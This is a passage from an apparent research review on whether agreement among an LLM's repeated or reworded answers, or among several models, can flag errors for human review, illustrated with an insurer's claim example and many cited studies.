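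These standard deviations appear to pool forecasts from 1999 to 2023, so a panel whose members always agreed but changed their forecasts over time would still look dispersed. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) point out that within single quarters, the simulated forecasts were visibly more concentrated than the human ones for most of the variables shown. That matches the European result. One encouraging exception was the pandemic in 2020, when output forecasts were unusually spread out for both the model and the people.

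The model also relied heavily on past forecasts from the panel it was imitating. Withholding current data raised its errors in forecasting output by 8% to 37%, but withholding the panel's previous medians as well raised them by 53% to 757%. A model that depends so much on the panel's last forecast is likely to repeat the panelists' shared error.

### Where a model's spread comes from

Graham and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer behind each of 6,075 responses to an American business survey and rate that person's optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. Within a quarter, the spread of the model's answers averaged 26% of the human spread when it had no earlier answers from the person it was playing, and 90% when it did.

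When an identical prompt was repeated three times, the model's answers had a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, compared with 16.5 for people's answers within a quarter. Repetition accounted for only about 4% of the total variance, so nearly all the model's spread came from differences in the information it received. An insurer's rewordings all contain the same facts and may therefore produce little spread even when the model is wrong. The study can't show whether disagreement is a sign of error, because an optimism rating has no right answer.

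The closest experiment to asking one model many times comes from Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) in *ChatMacro*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo the same question about US inflation every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, changing only the date. The model had no internet access, so asking it thousands of times could not supply the news it lacked. Its forecasts for the coming year hardly responded to new inflation figures, and its mean squared error for the current month was seven times that of the Cleveland Fed's published estimates.

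Disagreement may still have given some warning. The model's hourly forecasts were more dispersed than those it produced when asked to pretend the date was earlier. Its accuracy relative to the Cleveland Fed had also been much better for dates before its training data ended.

In one of those retrospective tests, the model's answers may have varied for a reason that doesn't apply to forecasters. When the model was told to answer as if it were May 2021 and forecast inflation a year ahead, 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%. The actual figure was 8.53%, although inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. Alam and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the outcome in training. If so, some answers were recalled from training and others were forecasts, and a rule that discards unusual answers would have removed the nearly correct 8.6%.

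The poor real-time accuracy reflects an older model without web search. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month live test in which GPT-5 with web search tied with the consensus of professional economists on a score that gives more weight to figures that move the stock market. Search reduces errors from missing news, but runs that find the same misleading article may still make the same mistake.

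The choice of prompt also affects the spread. Before collecting repeated inflation forecasts from Google's PaLM for *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) looked for a prompt whose answers changed little under small rewordings. That makes sense for someone who wants a reproducible average, but an insurer that chose its prompt this way would remove some of the disagreement that triggers human review, without necessarily making the answers more accurate.

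Using several different models would be closer to consulting a real panel, but their disagreement may come from quirks of the models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same company calls on thirteen measures. When the models disagreed about a call, financial analysts did not go on to disagree more, and the errors in their consensus forecasts were no larger. The models' disagreement was therefore a poor guide to the analysts' uncertainty, but this result doesn't show whether disagreement could reveal the models' own mistakes.

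Disagreement among people may better indicate which questions are hard for models. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions and found that the models did worse when the economists were divided. However, it judged the models against the economists' consensus, which is a less reliable answer key when the economists disagree.

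### Predictions to test

None of these survey experiments asked a model for density forecasts, so they can't repeat the comparison between disagreement and uncertainty that Zarnowitz and Lambros made. But questions with known answers allow a direct comparison between disagreement and error. The analogy with forecasters leads to four predictions:

1. **Many errors will be unanimous.** If a model's answers share most of their error, many of its mistakes will appear in every wording. The analogy is too pessimistic if most mistakes appear in only some wordings.
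2. **Extra attempts will soon stop helping.** Accuracy should level off after a modest number of attempts, because further answers leave the bias unchanged.
3. **The cause of the error will matter.** Disagreement should give better warning of occasional slips, such as mistakes in arithmetic, than of false beliefs or missing facts, which affect every run.
4. **New information will reveal more than new wording.** Giving some runs an additional relevant document should expose more repeated errors than rephrasing a question whose facts stay the same.

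## When a model keeps giving the same answer, how often is it right?

If a model's runs share most of their error, many of its mistakes should appear in all or nearly all of fifty runs. Ding tested this with 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, which allowed the answers to vary. Half of the question sets came from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. The other half came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

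For each set of 50 answers, Ding recorded the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and 0.31 to 0.59 on the mathematics questions. The mathematics figures are probably higher because wrong answers can be spread across a thousand numbers, whereas a science question has only three wrong options.

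The next table shows what a threshold of 0.8 would have done on the science questions. The last column follows from Ding's other figures.

| Model | Majority answer right | Answers accepted | Wrong among accepted | Share of all errors sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 61% |
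| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 29% |

GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%), compared with 52% for all its majority answers. Accepting only high-agreement answers would therefore have lowered its error rate by about four percentage points. The same rule would have lowered GPT-4.1 mini's error rate by twelve points, from 48% to 36%.

The larger model was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini, with an average agreement rate of 0.89 against 0.82, but no more accurate. When three quarters of a model's answers have high agreement, the agreement rate is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

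### Checks on the result

The participants did not record the exact model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions, a single prompt, 48 science questions and 20 answers per question. GPT-4.1 again had the higher agreement rate, 0.89 against 0.82, and both models were right on 48% of the questions. Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well for GPT-4.1, but with only 48 questions that difference could be due to chance.

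Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) raised the share of majority answers that were right by 6.6 percentage points in science and 8.0 in mathematics. Its effect on how well agreement works as a warning signal is less certain. In science, the error rate among high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%, a larger drop than in the overall error rate, but the rise in the correlation between agreement and correctness was only borderline. In mathematics, that correlation hardly changed.

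Some of the agreement depended more on the position of the options than on their content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions in two ways and asked each version 50 times. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models avoided option D, whatever it contained. The drops in accuracy are uncertain with so few questions, but a model can evidently repeat a letter 50 times partly because of the order of the options.

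On 50 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement rate had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was right. Stated confidence did best on a different measure, the average error rate as coverage grows, but the program could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable.

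### Errors that recur across prompts and providers

On average, two or three people wrote their own prompts for each question and gave them to the same model. Ding called GPT-4.1 confidently wrong if at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were right. It was confidently wrong for everyone who asked on 28% of the science questions, and for at least one person on 50%. A different prompt therefore exposed some of the errors but not others. More prompts per question might have exposed more.

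In a smaller exploratory test, Ding put 48 of the science questions to three Claude models from Anthropic, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions. Across all 48 questions, it was right on 58%, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%. When agreement was at least 80%, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%.

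The two providers' models also made some of the same mistakes. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. Their preferences for certain answer letters alone would have produced 27% to 38% agreement. The excess is statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet but not for Opus, for which there were only 12 such questions. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems. All four models missed six of the questions, but a few questions in the test seem to be ambiguous or have a faulty answer key, so the models may not have been wrong every time.

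The audit has other weaknesses. Ding chose his main comparisons after earlier analyses of the data, the participants may have shared code, and both tests are unusually hard. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length unless asked to. Ding left open whether models trained to reason would behave the same way.

### Models that reason

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched, comparing the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. He used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and collected eight answers to each question on five tests.

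Reasoning made two wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one mathematics test, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Disagreement should therefore reveal a smaller share of the errors. But there were also fewer errors, as the share of questions on which less than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

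Agreement remained useful for ranking answers, though less so with reasoning on. On the four tests other than that mathematics test, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one.

Althoubi also shows that lucky guesses limit what any score can achieve on questions with few possible answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right answers will be luck. A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so a score can do no better than chance at telling them apart:

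highest possible AUROC = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, had an agreement AUROC of only 0.605 on the graduate science questions. By the same reasoning, about half of its right answers were guesses, and no score could have had an AUROC above 0.735.

### Newer commercial models

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked five newer commercial models each question 50 times. The table gives results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between agreement and accuracy within groups of questions that have similar agreement rates.

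| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: gap | Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 20 | 10.1% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 35 | 20.5% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 18 | 15.1% | 54 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 22.9% | 36 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 52 | 5.3% | 69 |

On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement rate of 83.5% but was right on only 48.2% of the questions. In 11 of 15 combinations of model and test, the model's stated confidence was further from its accuracy than its agreement rate was.

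A small part of each gap comes from chance in sampling. A model that gives two verdicts equally often will have an average agreement rate of about 0.69 over five attempts, because the rate always counts whichever verdict was more common in those five. Wang and colleagues removed this effect by finding the most common answer in one set of 25 and measuring its share of the other 25. This shrank the gaps by less than two points.

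The choice of questions matters more. SimpleQA uses questions selected because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models, so it may include many that models tend to get wrong in the same way. An insurer's ordinary emails should contain fewer such questions.

The results differ sharply on a test that models find easy. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, five times each. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of the questions, and its majority answer was right on 99.0% of all the questions, so at most about 1% of its unanimous answers were wrong. The same calculation gives an upper limit below 6% for each of the five other large models. Some of these questions may have been in the models' training data, but the models did about as well on 77 questions from a test published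 later.

Ku stresses that when the large models were still wrong after a majority vote, they had typically repeated the error in all five attempts. That is less true of the errors an insurer would face if it sent out the model's first answer. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and the majority vote corrected 18 of them. A person who checked only the 75 or so questions without a unanimous answer would therefore have seen most of GPT-5's first-answer errors. Voting helped QwQ-32B, a smaller model, less, correcting 11 of about 57 first-answer errors.

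### Why a correlation does not settle a single case

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested whether consistent models tend to be accurate, which might seem a reason to trust a consistent answer. They had GPT-4o mini reword nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each, then gave 34 models the original questions and the rewordings. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

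Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 among models with at least 16 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they barely understand the question.

The accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation for the weakest models. Six of them, from several developers, had almost identical scores on all six tests, such as 22% on one set of science questions and 27% on another. That is unlikely unless they nearly always chose the same option number. A model that always answers "1" is consistent but right only about a quarter of the time. Rewording the question can't expose this, because the options stay in the same order.

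Even the positive correlation between consistency and accuracy among large models can't be used to decide which of a model's answers to trust. Suppose Model A is consistent on 90 of 100 questions and right on 90, while Model B is consistent on 70 and right on 70. The more consistent model is more accurate. But if nine of Model A's ten errors are on questions where it was consistent, it is right on 81 of those 90 questions and on 9 of the other 10. That is 90% in both groups, so knowing that an answer was consistent would not change the chance that it is right.

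A correlation between consistency and accuracy across one model's questions is more relevant, but it may come mainly from the difference between easy and hard questions. For example, a model might answer the easy half of an insurer's emails consistently and correctly every time. On the hard half, it might be consistent half the time and right half the time, with no link between the two. Consistent answers would then be right 83% of the time overall and inconsistent ones 50%, but among the hard emails, where the insurer most needs a warning, a consistent answer would be no more likely to be right than an inconsistent one.

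The first version of *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small models on hard science questions, stated that confidence on these problems does not indicate correctness. A later version narrowed the claim because confidence does indicate correctness across different questions.

Althoubi's main finding is that majority voting made small models less accurate on most of those questions (57% and 66% of them for two models). For example, if a model gives the right verdict on 40% of its attempts and the same wrong one on the other 60%, the majority of five attempts is right only 32% of the time, and the majority of fifty less than 10%. More attempts make the agreement rate more precise, but on such a question they also make the wrong verdict more likely to win the vote.

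### Disagreement without error

A review trigger can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging answers that differ even though none of them is wrong, as with the two fair answers to the Super Bowl question. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, on five models and three sets of questions.

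The scores predicted errors better when a question had only one reasonable reading. On highly ambiguous questions, low-entropy answers were wrong about as often as high-entropy ones.

They then trained a second model to estimate how ambiguous a question was and used its estimate to adjust the predicted chance of error. One test question asked how many levels the video game Pac-Man has. It has 256, but the difficulty stops increasing after 21, so both answers are acceptable. The predicted chance of error was 74% based on semantic entropy alone, and close to zero with the ambiguity estimate. For the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one right answer, the predicted chance of error was 1%.

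The adjustment also helped on average. The prediction rejection ratio is 0 if a system hands answers to a person at random and 1 if it hands over all the wrong ones first. For Qwen3-14B with semantic entropy, the adjustment raised this score from 0.42 to 0.51 on a set with many ambiguous questions and from 0.64 to 0.76 on ordinary trivia. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions.

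However, ambiguity is hard to recognise. The second model separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of at most 0.73, and it rated the Pac-Man question (0.53) only slightly more ambiguous than the sonnet question (0.44). Ambiguous questions are also not safe to ignore, since on the set with many of them, Qwen3-14B answered only 50% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 55% of the others, even though any acceptable answer counted as correct.

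On matters of judgement, there may be no single right answer. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used texts that several people had labelled as sarcastic or not, positive or negative, and offensive or not. On average, only 75% to 83% of the people chose the majority label.

Lu and colleagues trained models to output a confidence that matches this split. If three of five people find a message offensive, the ideal confidence is 60%, and a model that outputs 90% loses 0.3 of a possible reward of 1. They report that the training brought the models' confidence closer to human opinion without making their labels less accurate. One person who reviews a borderline joke only adds another opinion, whereas a claims specialist can settle the ankle bite case by reading the policy.

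### How training changes agreement

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, please users or solve problems.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a base model's agreement rate is often close to its accuracy. They suggest that this results from training, which penalises the model for giving too little probability to the text that actually follows. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on some group of questions but is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce the penalty by giving that answer slightly less probability, and training should make such an easy improvement.

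The argument requires that the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. It also applies only to training that rewards accurate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected long reasoning to disrupt the match, because the model doesn't know its answer in advance, and they expected the same of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

More than 650 experiments mostly supported them. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of three models, the base model and a version trained on example conversations were both fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in the third, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

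Long reasoning did not always cause overconfidence. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the alternatives. A threshold of 0.8 would have sent many of those right answers to a person.

Post-training may also change whether repeating a question or rewording it better reveals a model's uncertainty. Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that a larger share of the variance lay between wordings in the chat version, so repeating one wording would have missed more of its variation. Rewording hardly improved the base model's calibration, which was already good with a single wording.

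### Training a model to agree with itself

Some researchers train a model by asking it the same question several times, often 16, and rewarding the answers that match the most common one. This method needs no answer key and can work well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a mathematics model whose majority answers went from 66.4% to 85.2% correct.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model wrongly rejects the ankle bite claim in 60% of its attempts, enough training on that question would make it reject the claim every time, removing the disagreement that could have triggered a review by a claims specialist.

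In an experiment in *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a model's answers outpaced their accuracy. A small Qwen model was trained on competition problems, and agreement rose much faster when the reward was based on majority votes than when it was based on the true answers. With majority votes, agreement soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time.

The damage can be confined to the questions used in training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a model trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of its majority answers to those problems was right, and its answers to each problem were still becoming more consistent. Yet the model improved on two other mathematics tests.

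Wilson and colleagues explain how both can happen. A model learns from many questions at once, and any one question contributes less than 1% of the change in its own answer. If the wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the right votes add up. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the overall direction of learning intact. Reversing the same share by a common rule, which favoured short wrong answers over long right ones, destroyed it. Similarly, the forecasters' individual errors average out, but their shared error does not.

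Even so, accuracy did not rise as much as agreement. Training on votes mainly made the model's single answers match its majority answer more often, and a twin model trained on the true answers gave more accurate majority answers on new questions. In an extreme case reported in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a model's most likely answer was the same letter on every question, and its accuracy was 12%.

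Agreement can still be useful after such training. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives less weight to questions on which the votes are split and penalises the model's answers when there is little consensus. In a small Qwen model trained with part of this method, the chance that the majority answer was right still rose almost linearly with the number of votes it received. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes combining each answer's consistency with its correctness before calculating the reward, so that the model is rewarded less for repeating a mistake. This requires an answer key during training, and majority voting was meant to avoid the need for one.

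## What can reveal an error that a model repeats in every wording?

Five of the models Kant and colleagues tested answered the ankle bite question wrong every time, and rewording it might not have exposed the error. To catch such an error, an insurer has to compare the answer with something the error does not distort in the same way. It could ask other models the same question, or ask the same model a second question whose answer must be logically consistent with the first answer.

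### Comparing a model with its peers

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how much a model's answers differ from each other and how much they differ from the answers of similar models. Their program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scores a pair of answers close to 1 if the lists are alike. Self-similarity is the average score for pairs of answers from the model under test. Cross-similarity is the average for pairs that combine one of its answers with one from another model. Three measures follow:

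variation within the model = 1 − self-similarity

gap between models = self-similarity − cross-similarity

total = variation within the model + gap = 1 − cross-similarity

Suppose a model rejects the ankle bite claim both times someone asks. Of four other models, three accept it both times and one rejects it both times. If matching verdicts score 1 and conflicting ones 0, self-similarity is 1 and cross-similarity is 0.25. The variation within the model is 0, so a rule based on the model's agreement with itself would not send the verdict to review. The gap between the two similarities is 0.75, so the total of variation and gap is also 0.75.

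Hamidieh and colleagues call the variation in one model's answers "aleatoric" uncertainty. They call the disagreement between models "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether that model is the right one to ask. Statisticians normally use "aleatoric" for chance that no amount of study would remove, and "epistemic" for ignorance that more information could reduce. The labels don't suit the insurer's problem very well, because the policy settles the question about the ankle bite, and variation in one model's answers to it therefore reflects ignorance rather than chance.

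The main experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and 100 questions or texts from each of ten tasks. Both scores used ten answers to keep the comparison fair. The variation within a model was calculated from ten answers by that model, and the total from two answers by each of the five. The table gives averages over the five models, and its last two columns show accuracy after withholding the worst-scoring 20% of answers.

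| Task | AUROC: one model | AUROC: five models | Accuracy of the rest: one model | Accuracy of the rest: five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 57.2% | 57.5% |
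| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 39.5% | 40.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

Asking five models improved the AUROC on every task, but the benefit from withholding answers was much smaller. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points on average and fell on two tasks. One of those was TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions that several models might have learned from similar text.

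The gap is most useful for answers that a model gives consistently, where the agreement rate is least useful. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the tasks and examined the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most. In this group, wrong answers had significantly larger gaps than right ones. This difference shrank as the model's own answers varied more. Some earlier systems save money by consulting a second model only when the first one's answers vary, so they would skip these highly consistent answers. The comparison didn't use a threshold, so it doesn't show how many of the confident errors would have reached a reviewer.

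Asking the same model more often helped much less than asking different models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, going from five answers to 20 from the same model raised the average AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.77, while a single answer from each of five models gave 0.89. The small gain from extra answers fits the prediction that repeated attempts soon stop helping. Using answers from other models also helped detect errors by two commercial models on SimpleQA's factual questions, raising AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

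Adding other models' answers can backfire when the model under test is more accurate than the others. Llama was the most accurate of the five at school mathematics, and adding the others' answers lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63, presumably because their mistakes counted against its correct answers. Tasks with many acceptable answers cause a similar problem, since two good summaries may have little in common.

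For the same number of answers, the extra work comes mostly from running several models. On a single graphics processor, ten answers per question took 244 seconds from one model and 392 seconds from five, because the machine had to load each model in turn. Five processors in parallel took about 78 seconds. An insurer that uses commercial services would instead have to send its customers' details to several companies.

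### Do different models make different mistakes?

If all five models reject the ankle bite claim every time, the total is 0 and nobody reviews the verdict. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share some of their confident errors, which suggests that this is a real danger.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer on a much larger scale. In one collection of 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking underestimates the agreement to expect even from independent models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a tempting option misleads a panel of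 models whatever makes it tempting.

Recent models show the same pattern on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

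A review trigger can still use such a panel, because it only has to detect disagreement. Of the 305 questions, all 15 models were right on 95 and all were wrong on five. A rule that accepted an answer only when every model chose the same option would therefore have accepted at most 100 answers, with at most five errors, whereas Gemini alone made 29. But it would have sent at least 205 questions to a lawyer.

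### Better models share more of their errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after allowing for developer, size and, where they knew it, underlying design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

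The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, even if their errors are unrelated.

The problem remains when a second model grades the answer without answering the question first. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as graders and, after adjusting for accuracy, found that all nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

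Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on pairs of responses, where the task was to pick the better one. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models that were right 66% of the time on average. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent judges:

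effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The small open models shared few errors with the leading commercial ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. That might seem to make a small model the ideal second opinion. The trade-off is easy to estimate, because with only two possible verdicts, two wrong models always agree. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂,

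P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + correlation × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

The table applies this formula to the averages above, with a 92% accuracy for the commercial models.

| First model, second model | Both wrong | Verdicts differ | First model's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open, small open | 16% | 36% | 53% |
| Commercial, commercial | 5% | 6% | 40% |
| Commercial, small open | 4% | 35% | 55% |

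Two strong models make fewer mistakes in common than two weak ones, but these make up a larger share of their total mistakes. Replacing the second commercial model with a small open one would increase the proportion of the first model's errors that are exposed from 40% to 55%. However, reviewers would receive more than five times as many cases, and the first model would already be right in seven out of eight of them.

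Part of the trend may come from the questions. Strong models fail mainly on questions that are misleading or have a faulty answer key, and even unrelated models would tend to give the same "wrong" answer to those. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation hardly changed. However, they measured difficulty by how well the small models did, and a question that is hard for a weak model may not mislead a strong one.

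### When the whole panel is wrong

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for asking several models. One model produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four models from different developers each solved the problem once, and their most common answer was used to choose which candidate to accept. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, this method was 56.7% accurate, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates. On graduate science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

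Liu also counted how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, an error that no rule based on their agreement can catch. The last column of the table is calculated from his other figures.

| Questions | Most common answer wrong | All four give the same wrong answer | Share of wrong answers that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Olympiad problems | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
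| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 63.1% | 3.0% | 5% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 54.2% | 14.3% | 26% |

Liu's panel was right on only 37% of the GPQA science questions. That looks oddly low, because one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 63% of the GPQA questions in Ding's exploratory test, so something in the set-up may have held the models back. On school mathematics, the panel made few mistakes, but about half of them were unanimous, so a low error rate does not guarantee that disagreement will reveal the errors that remain.

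Liu derives a formula for this floor from the number of models M, their average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability s that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer:

floor = sᴹ × P(all M are wrong)

P(all M are wrong) = product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1

Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.16% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 7%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and all of those errors are unanimous. If an open question has enough plausible wrong answers to lower s to 0.5, the floor falls to about 0.4%. An insurer would therefore learn more by asking which clause decides the claim than by asking only whether the policy pays.

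Using models that are likely to fail differently might also help reveal a repeated error. Choosing models from different companies is a weak way to do this, because in Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of commercial models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their responses to open-ended prompts together. The more patterns two texts share, the smaller the combined file. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the chance-adjusted rate of shared errors on ten other tests was about half as high for the most different pairs of models as for the most similar ones. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict this rate. The relationship is modest, and the paper left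 open whether choosing models this way would make a panel more reliable.

Models' forecasting errors are also strongly correlated, for a partly different reason. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because even two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. But the site's human forecasters were much more accurate, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a bias that switching between them would not have exposed.

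### Questions whose answers must fit together

The other remedy needs only one model. Someone asks it for the probability that a statement is true and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that the opposite is true. If the model gives a 70% probability that the policy pays for the ankle bite and a 60% probability that it doesn't, the two add up to 130%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

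Asking about the opposite statement can expose a tendency that ordinary rewording does not reveal. A model that agrees with whatever statement it reads will accept "the policy pays" in every wording, but it will also accept "the policy does not pay." The insurer's fifth wording already used this kind of reversal by asking whether to reject the claim.

In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested three small open models in a simulated social network. A model read a claim, its own previous probability for that claim and four other agents' probabilities, then gave a new probability. For the opposite claim, Imel and Qi replaced every probability p with 1 − p, so the information stayed the same. They used 24 invented situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue.

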